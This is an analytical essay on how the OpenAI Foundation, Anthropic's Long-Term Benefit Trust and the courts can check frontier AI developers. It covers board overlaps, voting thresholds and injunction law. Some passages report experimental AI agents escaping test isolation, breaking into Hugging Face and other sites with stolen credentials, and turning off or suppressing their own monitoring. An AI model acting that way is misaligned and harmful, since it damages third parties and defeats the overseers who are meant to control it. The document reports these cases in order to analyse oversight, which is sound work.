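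The agreement has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent, which a future attorney general could give. The Foundation also keeps its main powers only while it holds its Class N stock, which its own board can decide to give up. Giving up the stock would presumably count as a change of control and so require 21 days' notice.

If OpenAI breaks a term, California can take it to the San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement sets no fines or other automatic penalties. A judge could fairly easily order OpenAI to publish a late report or appoint a missing director. It would be much harder to prove that directors had thought about profits when they approved a risky model. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the states could in principle act if the committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons, but they would need evidence of those reasons,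 and most of it would be in private board papers.

### Nine of eleven directors

In the summer of 2026, all ten of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. On September 9 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the Commerce Department's testing body, meeting the one-year deadline seven weeks early. The Foundation says he will join the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards, including Altman, whose decisions the Foundation is supposed to check.

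The overlap is awkward even on the safety committee. In 2024 its other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, who all sit on the company's board. If they are still members, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano three to two.

Several directors also do business with OpenAI. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a large customer. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July 2026 run banks that buy its products. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors on the board before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, adds that Altman and D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement.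 The agreement lets the company's board decide whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

The Foundation has a financial reason to want fast releases. Its stake is worth about $200 billion, and it will receive more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. The company's directors must ignore profits when they decide about safety, but they know that the Foundation's grants depend on those profits.

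The committee may also lack staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. When a lawyer asked Taylor in court about safety researchers at the Foundation, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Without its own staff, the committee would have to rely largely on what the company's managers tell it.

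One advantage of overlapping boards is that directors who sit on both know what the company is doing and can act at once, as the board did in 2023. But this helps only if they are willing to put the mission first, and the directors who took that position most firmly in 2023 lost their seats.

### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its questions had delayed a release while it waited for data. He also said that nobody at the company had resisted.

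Kolter's testimony is meaningful evidence, since he was under oath and the delays hurt a company in a close race. But he did not say which models the committee had delayed, for how long or why, and he did not describe a case in which the company wanted to launch and the committee forced it to wait. The delays may also date from before the 2025 agreements, because the committee was already a year old by then. The committee is not publicly known to have permanently stopped a model.

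Other delays at OpenAI had different causes. The company held back GPT-5.6 because the federal government asked it to. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026 after failing to rule out critical hacking abilities, and that its safety policy required the slowdown. OpenAI last updated that policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. As of September 2026, the policy did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

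The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more worrying case. OpenAI staff had noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. On June 27 they linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed a server on July 4, and the company resumed its hacking tests three days later. These decisions concerned safety in development, which is part of the committee's remit, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but by then the agents had attacked another company.

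### Did the agreements change much?

The attorneys general have done little in public under the agreements, and any meetings they have held with OpenAI have been private. Bonta's office investigated the Hugging Face break-in and sued both the Foundation and the company in November 2026. The suit, described in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws at its head. These laws allow penalties, which the 2025 agreement does not.

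There is a good case that the states gained real power over OpenAI. If they hadn't intervened, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business, and the states would have had almost no say in how it was run. They now have specific written terms, a named court and a right to regular meetings, whereas before 2025 they would mostly have had to argue about directors' general duties. OpenAI also met the agreement's clearest deadline by appointing Christiano.

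Fried and Reiter think little changed, but they are mainly worried about investors. The nonprofit's directors still control the business and may still put the mission ahead of profits, so a crisis like the one in 2023 could happen again. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had, which partly supports their view that little changed.

Other critics fear that the Foundation will do too little. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), some said the deal had many gaps. Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit gave up day-to-day management, the profits above the old cap and the right to govern AGI once OpenAI builds it. On matters other than safety and security, the nonprofit can now do little except replace directors and veto a short list of corporate changes.

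Both groups are partly right, because the agreements protect the company's structure much better than they control its models. OpenAI would find it hard to remove the Foundation quietly, but it could release a dangerous model without telling either state if the committee agreed or did not know enough to object. If the committee stopped a model that Altman and most of the staff wanted to launch, the agreements would not prevent the staff from threatening to leave again. The attorneys general could support the committee in court, which nobody did for the board in 2023, but a court could not order researchers to stay.

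OpenAI expects to go public in 2027 or sooner, which may put the agreements under more strain. The company could ask the attorneys general to modify the terms, though they would be free to refuse. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he would not be surprised by such a request if the structure lowers the price investors will pay.

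## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic went public in November 2026, before OpenAI, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust still chooses most of its directors. The trustees own no Anthropic stock, and investors have no role in choosing them. The trustees can replace directors who seem careless about safety, but they cannot veto the release of a model. Anthropic's founders and employees can reportedly overrule the trustees by acting together.

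### From trustee to director to release

The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single Class T share. The share pays no dividends, but it lets the trust elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. Fried and Reiter think the trust can remove its directors at any time, with or without a reason.

The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company. Anthropic picked the first five in 2023, after a year-long search. The trustees don't gain financially from a rising share price, though they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

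The Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named people. It shares Anthropic's aim of balancing stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, explains that Anthropic can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The public apparently cannot enforce them. Because the trust is not a charity, state attorneys general do not supervise it as they do the OpenAI Foundation.

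The trustees' power over a release is indirect. If they learned on Monday that Anthropic planned to launch a dangerous model on Thursday, they could ask the directors they had elected to stop it. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with others, who could order the chief executive to wait, or dismiss him. But the new directors would have to learn about the model, meet and vote within three days. The law would also require them to balance the same three interests themselves, not simply follow the trustees' wishes. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly.

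The directors elected by the trust have not always been able to act alone, even when united. Fried and Reiter found that Anthropic's charter allowed some decisions to require either 61 percent of the directors or the consent of one director chosen by investors. The trust elected only four of seven directors, or 57 percent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the 61 percent rule from its charter in September 2026, though an unpublished agreement with investors probably still gives their director some powers.

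The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major transactions. Fried and Reiter put the notice period at five days. According to loops, these transactions include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. An ordinary launch might not count as a transfer, because Anthropic keeps the weights.

Anthropic's safety policy partly filled this gap. Under the October 2024 version, if the chief executive and the person in charge of the policy decided to deploy a model after a full assessment of its capabilities, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead. The policy did not give the trustees the power to refuse. Anthropic relaxed the policy in February 2026.

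It is less clear whether the trust can veto a change to Anthropic's stated public benefit. Fried and Reiter list such a veto in a table comparing the company with OpenAI, but elsewhere they write that the trust has no veto rights of this kind. The trust has some protection against losing its majority. The company can't change the number of directors without the trust's consent, unless it is adding seats and the trust gets at least half of them.

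### What public investors bought

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed the registration statement a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. The preliminary document, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of stock. According to its cover, the details could change before the sale.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
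| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

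Anthropic priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each on November 18, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic expected the sale to close on November 20 and was due to issue the Class F share immediately before closing.

The founders have more than 50.1 percent of the vote because they also own Class A stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion in all. That is roughly a tenth of the company, so their total vote is probably at least 55 percent. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which would leave the seven with about 2 percent of the company, but they would keep the Class F share and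 its votes.

Public shareholders will therefore lose any general vote in which the founders jointly oppose them. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, and public shareholders could decide the result. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

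After that, Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a reprint of a Reuters report, notes that companies once commonly used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers. Staggered terms would slow down anyone who bought up Anthropic's shares to change its direction. The company has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone who doesn't care about its mission. The directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit.

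### Who can end the trust

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and included a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors, because Anthropic reasoned that by then it would have more experience and more would be at stake.

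Anthropic did not announce the share of votes stockholders need to override the trust. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives it as 85 percent of voting power from November 2025, with another route requiring 75 percent of the founders' voting stock. This is weak evidence, because an AI model checked the entry. loops also found no clause in the September 2026 charter that let stockholders override the trust, and inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust's unpublished agreement. Still, 85 percent fits Anthropic's description of the required vote as a very large majority.

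If votes had been divided by ownership in early 2026, Anthropic's seven founders would have held about 12.9 percent of them. This figure is based on an estimate, cited by Fried and Reiter, that each founder's stake was worth $7 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. Ending the trust would have taken 85 percent of all votes. Without the founders' support, its opponents would have needed about 98 percent of the other votes, so holders of just 2.2 percent of all votes could have blocked them. With the founders' support, the opponents would have needed about 83 percent of the other votes.

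The founders may have been able to block the failsafe by themselves. They held 12.9 percent of the equity. If non-voting stock made up more than about 14 percent of the company, that stake would have carried more than 15 percent of the votes, which was enough to block it.

The new structure gives the founders far more control over the trust's future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and does not include outside investors in that group. This is consistent with a September report in Business Standard, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), that employees would get special stock to break ties on some corporate issues.

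If overruling the trust takes the Class F share and a simple majority of employees' Class E votes, four of the seven founders could commit the Class F share and would then need 501 of every 1,000 employee votes. Public shareholders could not change the outcome, even if they were unanimous. The real threshold for employees may be higher than a simple majority.

If Anthropic had kept the 85 percent rule and counted Class F and Class A votes together, public shareholders could not have ended the trust alone, because Class A has only 499 of every 1,000 votes. The founders, who have the other 501, would have needed 349 Class A votes to reach the required 850. A rule that relies on employees instead would probably be easier for the founders to use, because they lead the company and know its staff.

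The trust is an outside check only if management can't dismiss it, and Anthropic's management includes two of its founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. If Mowshowitz is right, management can't dismiss the trust alone but can with employees' support. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 to get their chief executive back, and Anthropic's employees could achieve much the same result by voting.

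### Seats filled and left empty

Of the trust's first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving in October 2026. Paul Christiano, another of the five, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The trust had only three members in January 2026, after Anthropic announced the appointment of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The trustees appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. Cuéllar had left by late October, when Lichtenberg counted four trustees and one empty seat. One of the four, Richard Fontaine, runs a national security think tank.

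Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems a fair description of its current members, who know a great deal about public health, finance, defence and physics. Unlike Christiano, none is mainly known for research on controlling AI systems. A trustee doesn't need that background to see that a director is neglecting safety, but it would help them judge a disagreement among the company's researchers about whether a model was dangerous.

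The trust was also slow to fill a seat on Anthropic's board. Jay Kreps resigned as a director in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on October 7. By loops's count, this left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders. The chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest, so for at least four months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others. The trust could have ended this at any time by electing a director.

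Sources disagree about which directors the trust had chosen. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei among them as of April 2026 and treat Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, as a stockholders' choice. loops treats Amodei as the stockholders' choice and Liddell as the trust's, having worked out Liddell's position by elimination. If Fried and Reiter are right, one of the four directors who gave the trust its majority was Amodei, a co-founder who helped run the company.

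According to The Information, the trustees also often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. They may have influenced Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Mythos only to selected partners, but they had no power to order a limited release, so any influence must have come through advice or through the directors they had elected. There is no public report of the trustees removing a director over a model.

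Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee too. KSL reported in October that the committee's members were Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Because it is a board committee, the trust can influence it only by choosing directors.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case for a failsafe

Fried and Reiter base much of their argument about mission guardians on Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-member board on which nine independent directors would choose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

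The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. According to the board, its objections in 2008 persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The disagreements became public in July 2021, when the directors announced that the Israeli licensee would lose its licence. They wanted to end sales in the territories Israel had controlled since 1967. But under Israeli law, the licensee could not refuse to sell there while selling in the rest of the country, so in practice the company would have had to leave Israel.

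At least six US states told their pension funds to sell investments in Unilever. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the licensee permanent rights to keep selling the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. Critics usually say that guardians will do too little, because nobody can pay them according to how much they benefit humanity, and because investors, founders and employees with stock will all press for profit. Fried and Reiter accept this, but argue that guardians may also do too much, since nobody can replace them if they pursue a cause recklessly.

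It is unclear how much the ice-cream dispute harmed Unilever's investors. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results. Its chief executive later left, but this followed an unpopular attempt to buy another business and the arrival of an activist investor, so the dispute was at most one cause of the departure. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

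The directors lost on their main demand but won some concessions. In the 2022 settlement, Unilever promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. The directors later accused it of breaking both promises.

Fried and Reiter's remedy for guardians who do too much is a failsafe that lets stockholders dismiss them. It works mainly as a deterrent, since trustees who know they can be dismissed will avoid extreme decisions. Investors would probably hesitate to use it when humanity was in danger, because they would be in danger too and would fear public criticism. Fried and Reiter admit that a failsafe also makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they don't claim to know which arrangement is best for society.

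They are probably too optimistic about how investors would behave if the danger were uncertain. Suppose a release would earn stockholders a gain $G$, a disaster would cost the world $H$, and stockholders would bear a fraction $s$ of that cost. If the chance of disaster is $p$, and the gain to stockholders is the only benefit, stockholders would want to overrule cautious trustees, at the world's expense, whenever

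$$\frac{G}{H} < p < \frac{G}{sH}.$$

If a release would bring a gain of $10 billion but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and stockholders would bear 5 percent of that cost, society should stop the release when the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. Stockholders would not want to stop it until the chance passed 20 percent. A trust is most useful when the chance is between those two figures, and a failsafe controlled by investors would be most dangerous in the same range. Anthropic made a version of this argument in 2023, when it justified the trust by citing the costs AI could impose on people who have no contract with the company.

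### Does a failsafe make the trust powerless?

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* takes the opposite view to Fried and Reiter. It points out that stockholders may be able to overrule or abolish the trust, and that the public did not know how many of them would have to agree. If investors can easily do this, the trustees might never dare to oppose them, and outsiders would see only that the trust had not acted.

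This criticism was strong while the threshold was unknown, but it looks weaker if the threshold was 85 percent. Outside investors would have found it extremely hard to gather that many votes against the founders' wishes, and the new structure seems to protect the trust from outside investors even better. The trust is much weaker against the founders, who run Anthropic and are therefore the people a safety guardian would most often need to restrain. Their employees also own stock, which gives them a financial reason to support a profitable launch.

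The new structure also weakens Fried and Reiter's case for Anthropic, which they published in May, before the filing. They praised the failsafe because it let investors remove guardians. If only founders and employees can now use it, public shareholders have lost most of that protection. The founders have become something like mission guardians, because they will own little of the company if they keep their pledges, and investors cannot remove them. In the filing, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors will have to trust the founders to judge when to give up profits, as Unilever had to trust the directors of Ben & Jerry's.

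The argument rests on only three companies, so there is little evidence to test it. Fried and Reiter leave out the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk because the bodies that control them need the companies to make money and so have little reason to quarrel with investors. They also leave out Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors. The remaining companies are Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, which had no failsafe and suffered a crisis, and Anthropic, which had a failsafe and avoided a crisis. Even if the failsafe made no difference and two of the three companies were bound to have a crisis, there would be a one in three chance that Anthropic was the company that avoided one.

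Anthropic's trust dates only from 2023, so it has also had little time to fail. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever went two decades before falling out in public. Fried and Reiter say they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis, and mention its youth and the particular people in charge as possible reasons. They are still confident that the failsafe makes a crisis much less likely.

The two failures also suggest that the guardians had enough power to start a dispute but not to win it. The Ben & Jerry's directors could announce the end of a licence, but Unilever controlled the business and gave the licensee what it needed. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay. A failsafe might discourage guardians from starting such disputes, but so might clearer powers, such as a right to delay a specific release for a fixed time. Anthropic's trustees have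 no such right, so in a serious dispute about a model they would have to start by replacing directors.

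## Court orders against AI developers

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, a judge can directly order a company to stop a release. But someone has to sue first, and the judge has to find that the company has probably broken a law. Courts have quickly made OpenAI keep data it would have deleted and drop product names that other companies claimed. No court appears to have made an AI developer change how it tests models for safety. California asked for such an order when it sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026.

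### Who can sue

To sue an AI developer in US federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury, past or imminent, that the developer caused and the court can remedy. A researcher who merely thinks a model is dangerous can't sue. Hugging Face could probably sue OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, because federal computer-crime law lets victims ask for an injunction.

People harmed by a chatbot can also ask a court to limit what it does. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit in which a plaintiff called Doe asks a judge to stop OpenAI from providing therapy through ChatGPT. A company can itself sue to block a government's decision, as Anthropic did in its dispute over military use.

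State attorneys general have more freedom to sue than private people do. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can sue over any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice without showing that anyone lost money. A private person can sue under the same law only after losing money or property.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

A case can take years to reach trial, so a plaintiff who wants to stop a developer sooner asks for a preliminary injunction. In the most urgent cases, a judge can first issue a temporary restraining order, sometimes within hours. If a federal judge issues one without hearing the other side, it normally lasts no more than 14 days.

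Since *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a plaintiff in federal court has had to show four things to get a preliminary injunction:

1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
2. Without the injunction, the plaintiff is likely to suffer harm that money could not later repair.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours an injunction.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

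*Winter* was about whether the Navy's sonar training would hurt whales. The lower courts had thought a possibility of irreparable harm was enough for a preliminary injunction, but the Supreme Court required that the harm be likely. That could matter a great deal for AI. If someone proved that an experiment had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected harm would be very large, but a judge might well find that the harm was not likely.

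In 1986 the federal judge Richard Posner put the underlying idea as a formula. If $p$ is the probability that the plaintiff should win, $H$ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff from a wrongful refusal, and $D$ is the irreparable harm to the defendant from a wrongful injunction, the judge should grant the injunction when

$$pH > (1-p)D.$$

A plaintiff with a 30 percent chance of winning would need $H$ to be more than 2.3 times $D$. Under *Winter*, the same plaintiff would usually lose no matter how large $H$ was. Some federal courts, including those in California, are more flexible when the hardship falls heavily on one side.

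California's state courts, where the attorney general sued OpenAI, use a test closer to Posner's formula. They weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm to each side, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. When the government seeks an injunction under a statute that expressly allows one, such as the Unfair Competition Law, and shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

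Private plaintiffs, unlike the State of California, usually have to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if an injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted. That bond could be very large if the injunction delays a frontier model.

### What happens to a company that disobeys

Disobeying a court order is contempt. Judges use civil contempt to try to force a company to comply. They can impose a fine that grows every day, or jail an executive who is able to comply but refuses. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. A federal injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps the company break it, so a cloud provider that did so could be in contempt too.

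California's fixed penalties are small compared with the $10 million a day in the proposed FRONTIER Act. A company that intentionally breaks an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law owes up to $6,000 for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. One violation a day would cost up to about $2.2 million a year. The state could allege thousands of violations, but executives of a company as rich as OpenAI would probably worry more about jail and about investors' reaction to a finding of contempt.

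Contempt works best when the order is clear. In federal court, a judge should not hold a company in civil contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order prohibited the company's conduct. A company ordered to make its testing "safe" could nearly always raise such a doubt.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on experimental OpenAI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

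OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. Within two weeks, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Sam Altman telling OpenAI to keep everything related to the incident, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Their letter was not a court order, but a company that expects a lawsuit already has a legal duty to preserve evidence, and a judge can later punish it for destroying any.

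California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September. Bonta sued OpenAI seven weeks later in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The suit gives the state a better way to get the rest of what it requested, because it can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its staff testify.

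OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier incidents at the software repository RubyGems, the German website DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In another incident, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's system for storing passwords and keys. These incidents matter to the state's case because a judge is more likely to order changes if the problem seems likely to recur.

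The state makes two kinds of claim:

- **Unfair competition.** OpenAI told the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant monitoring. The state alleges that this was misleading, since OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own policies.
- **Public nuisance.** This is an old legal category for conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the whole community shares, such as a business that pollutes a river. The state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

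The first claim looks easier to prove, because the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with what its staff knew. But it might achieve less, because if misleading the public were the only violation, OpenAI could comply by describing its tests accurately without changing them. To force OpenAI to change the tests, the state probably has to show that the tests themselves were an unfair or unlawful practice, or a nuisance.

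Nuisance claims against whole lines of business are unpredictable. OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company is a wrong against that company, not the public. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrow view of nuisance in 2021, when it threw out a judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. California's courts took a broader view and held three companies liable for promoting lead paint decades earlier, but that case began in 2000, reached judgment in 2014, and settled in 2019 for $305 million, about a quarter of the original award.

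### What California wants, and what OpenAI says

Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the danger, the profits from OpenAI's allegedly risky practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, OpenAI would owe $200,000. If a judge counted a million misleading communications to Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In an earlier case about surgical mesh, a California court counted misleading communications this way, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million.

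OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also told Boone that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

The complaint that OpenAI is being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's agents also broke into outside systems that summer. An injunction would normally bind only OpenAI and those acting with it, so its competitors could keep running similar tests. This is a good argument for industry-wide rules but a weak legal defence. It may even help the state, which has to persuade a judge that the break-in was foreseeable. OpenAI could hardly deny that if every major laboratory had identified the problem.

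OpenAI's repairs are a better defence, because a judge grants an injunction to prevent future harm and OpenAI can argue that it has already removed the danger. Bonta responds by citing OpenAI's own later findings. Boone reports that in early October the company disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, the company published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

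Bonta does not seem to be relying on the 2025 agreement that let OpenAI restructure. The complaint's heading cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance laws, and press accounts mention no claim for breach of the agreement. Leaving it out makes sense, because to prove a breach of its safety clauses the state would mostly have to show what happened in the boardroom, while to win on unfair competition or nuisance it can concentrate on what happened in the tests.

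SB 53, the state's AI transparency law, isn't cited at the head of the complaint either, although it penalises large developers for breaking their published safety frameworks. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a violation of another law can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company announced the break-in. By December 5, 19 days after the filing, there were no public reports of a ruling or of a request for a preliminary injunction. The lack of a reported request is surprising if the state believes the next test could damage a hospital or a power grid. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) lists both among the targets mentioned in the complaint. Perhaps the state wants OpenAI's documents first, since a request that failed for lack of evidence would weaken the rest of the case.

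Other states want similar orders. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1 over the safety of ChatGPT. The state is seeking an injunction as well as damages and penalties, partly on the ground of public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### Musk's attempt to undo the restructuring

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars and later started a competitor, xAI. He sued in federal court in August 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity he had funded. That November, he asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming an ordinary for-profit company.

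Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on March 4, 2025, 95 days after the request, and offered an early trial instead. She accepted that using a charity's money to fund its conversion into a business could cause irreparable harm, but she found the evidence for Musk's central claim too evenly balanced to show that he was likely to win. Under Posner's formula, even odds would have been enough if Musk's side faced the greater harm.

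OpenAI finished restructuring on October 28, 2025, six months before the trial began. By the time of the trial, it would have been far harder to undo the change without hurting investors and employees who had relied on it. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. Musk said he would appeal, but the restructuring still stands.

A company can survive a serious challenge without winning the main argument. The jury's finding did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the Italian fine against OpenAI was overturned on a question of jurisdiction.

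Two months after Musk lost his request for an injunction, the attorneys general of Delaware and California got OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. Unlike Musk, they had the leverage to do this without first persuading a judge that they were likely to win. Musk was also an awkward representative of the public because he was a competitor of OpenAI.

### An order to keep users' chats

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. It and other publishers wanted to study ChatGPT's answers for copied text, but OpenAI normally deleted a chat within 30 days of a user's request to delete it. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output data it would otherwise delete.

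The order took effect immediately. It covered most individual users of ChatGPT and many businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, but not Enterprise customers. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. A more senior judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new data lasted 136 days, until September 26, but it still had to keep what it had already saved.

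Wang reversed a decision that affected hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI complied while objecting. This was easy for several reasons. Courts routinely order parties to preserve evidence, and Wang did not have to decide whether OpenAI had infringed anyone's copyright. The order also let OpenAI keep ChatGPT running. The publishers could check compliance fairly easily by asking for samples and seeing whether the records existed.

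Users bore most of the burden but had little say in the order. Someone who had told ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the chat could no longer count on it being erased. A court can act quickly partly because it hears from only a few of the people its order affects.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has made companies destroy models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used some customers' photos to develop face recognition software. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about face recognition and kept photos from accounts they had closed. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with them.

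WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to similar terms in 2022. Its Kurbo app had collected data from children as young as eight without proper parental consent. The company had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, and pay $1.5 million. A court issued the Kurbo order, whereas the FTC issued the Everalbum order itself. Both companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that resisted.

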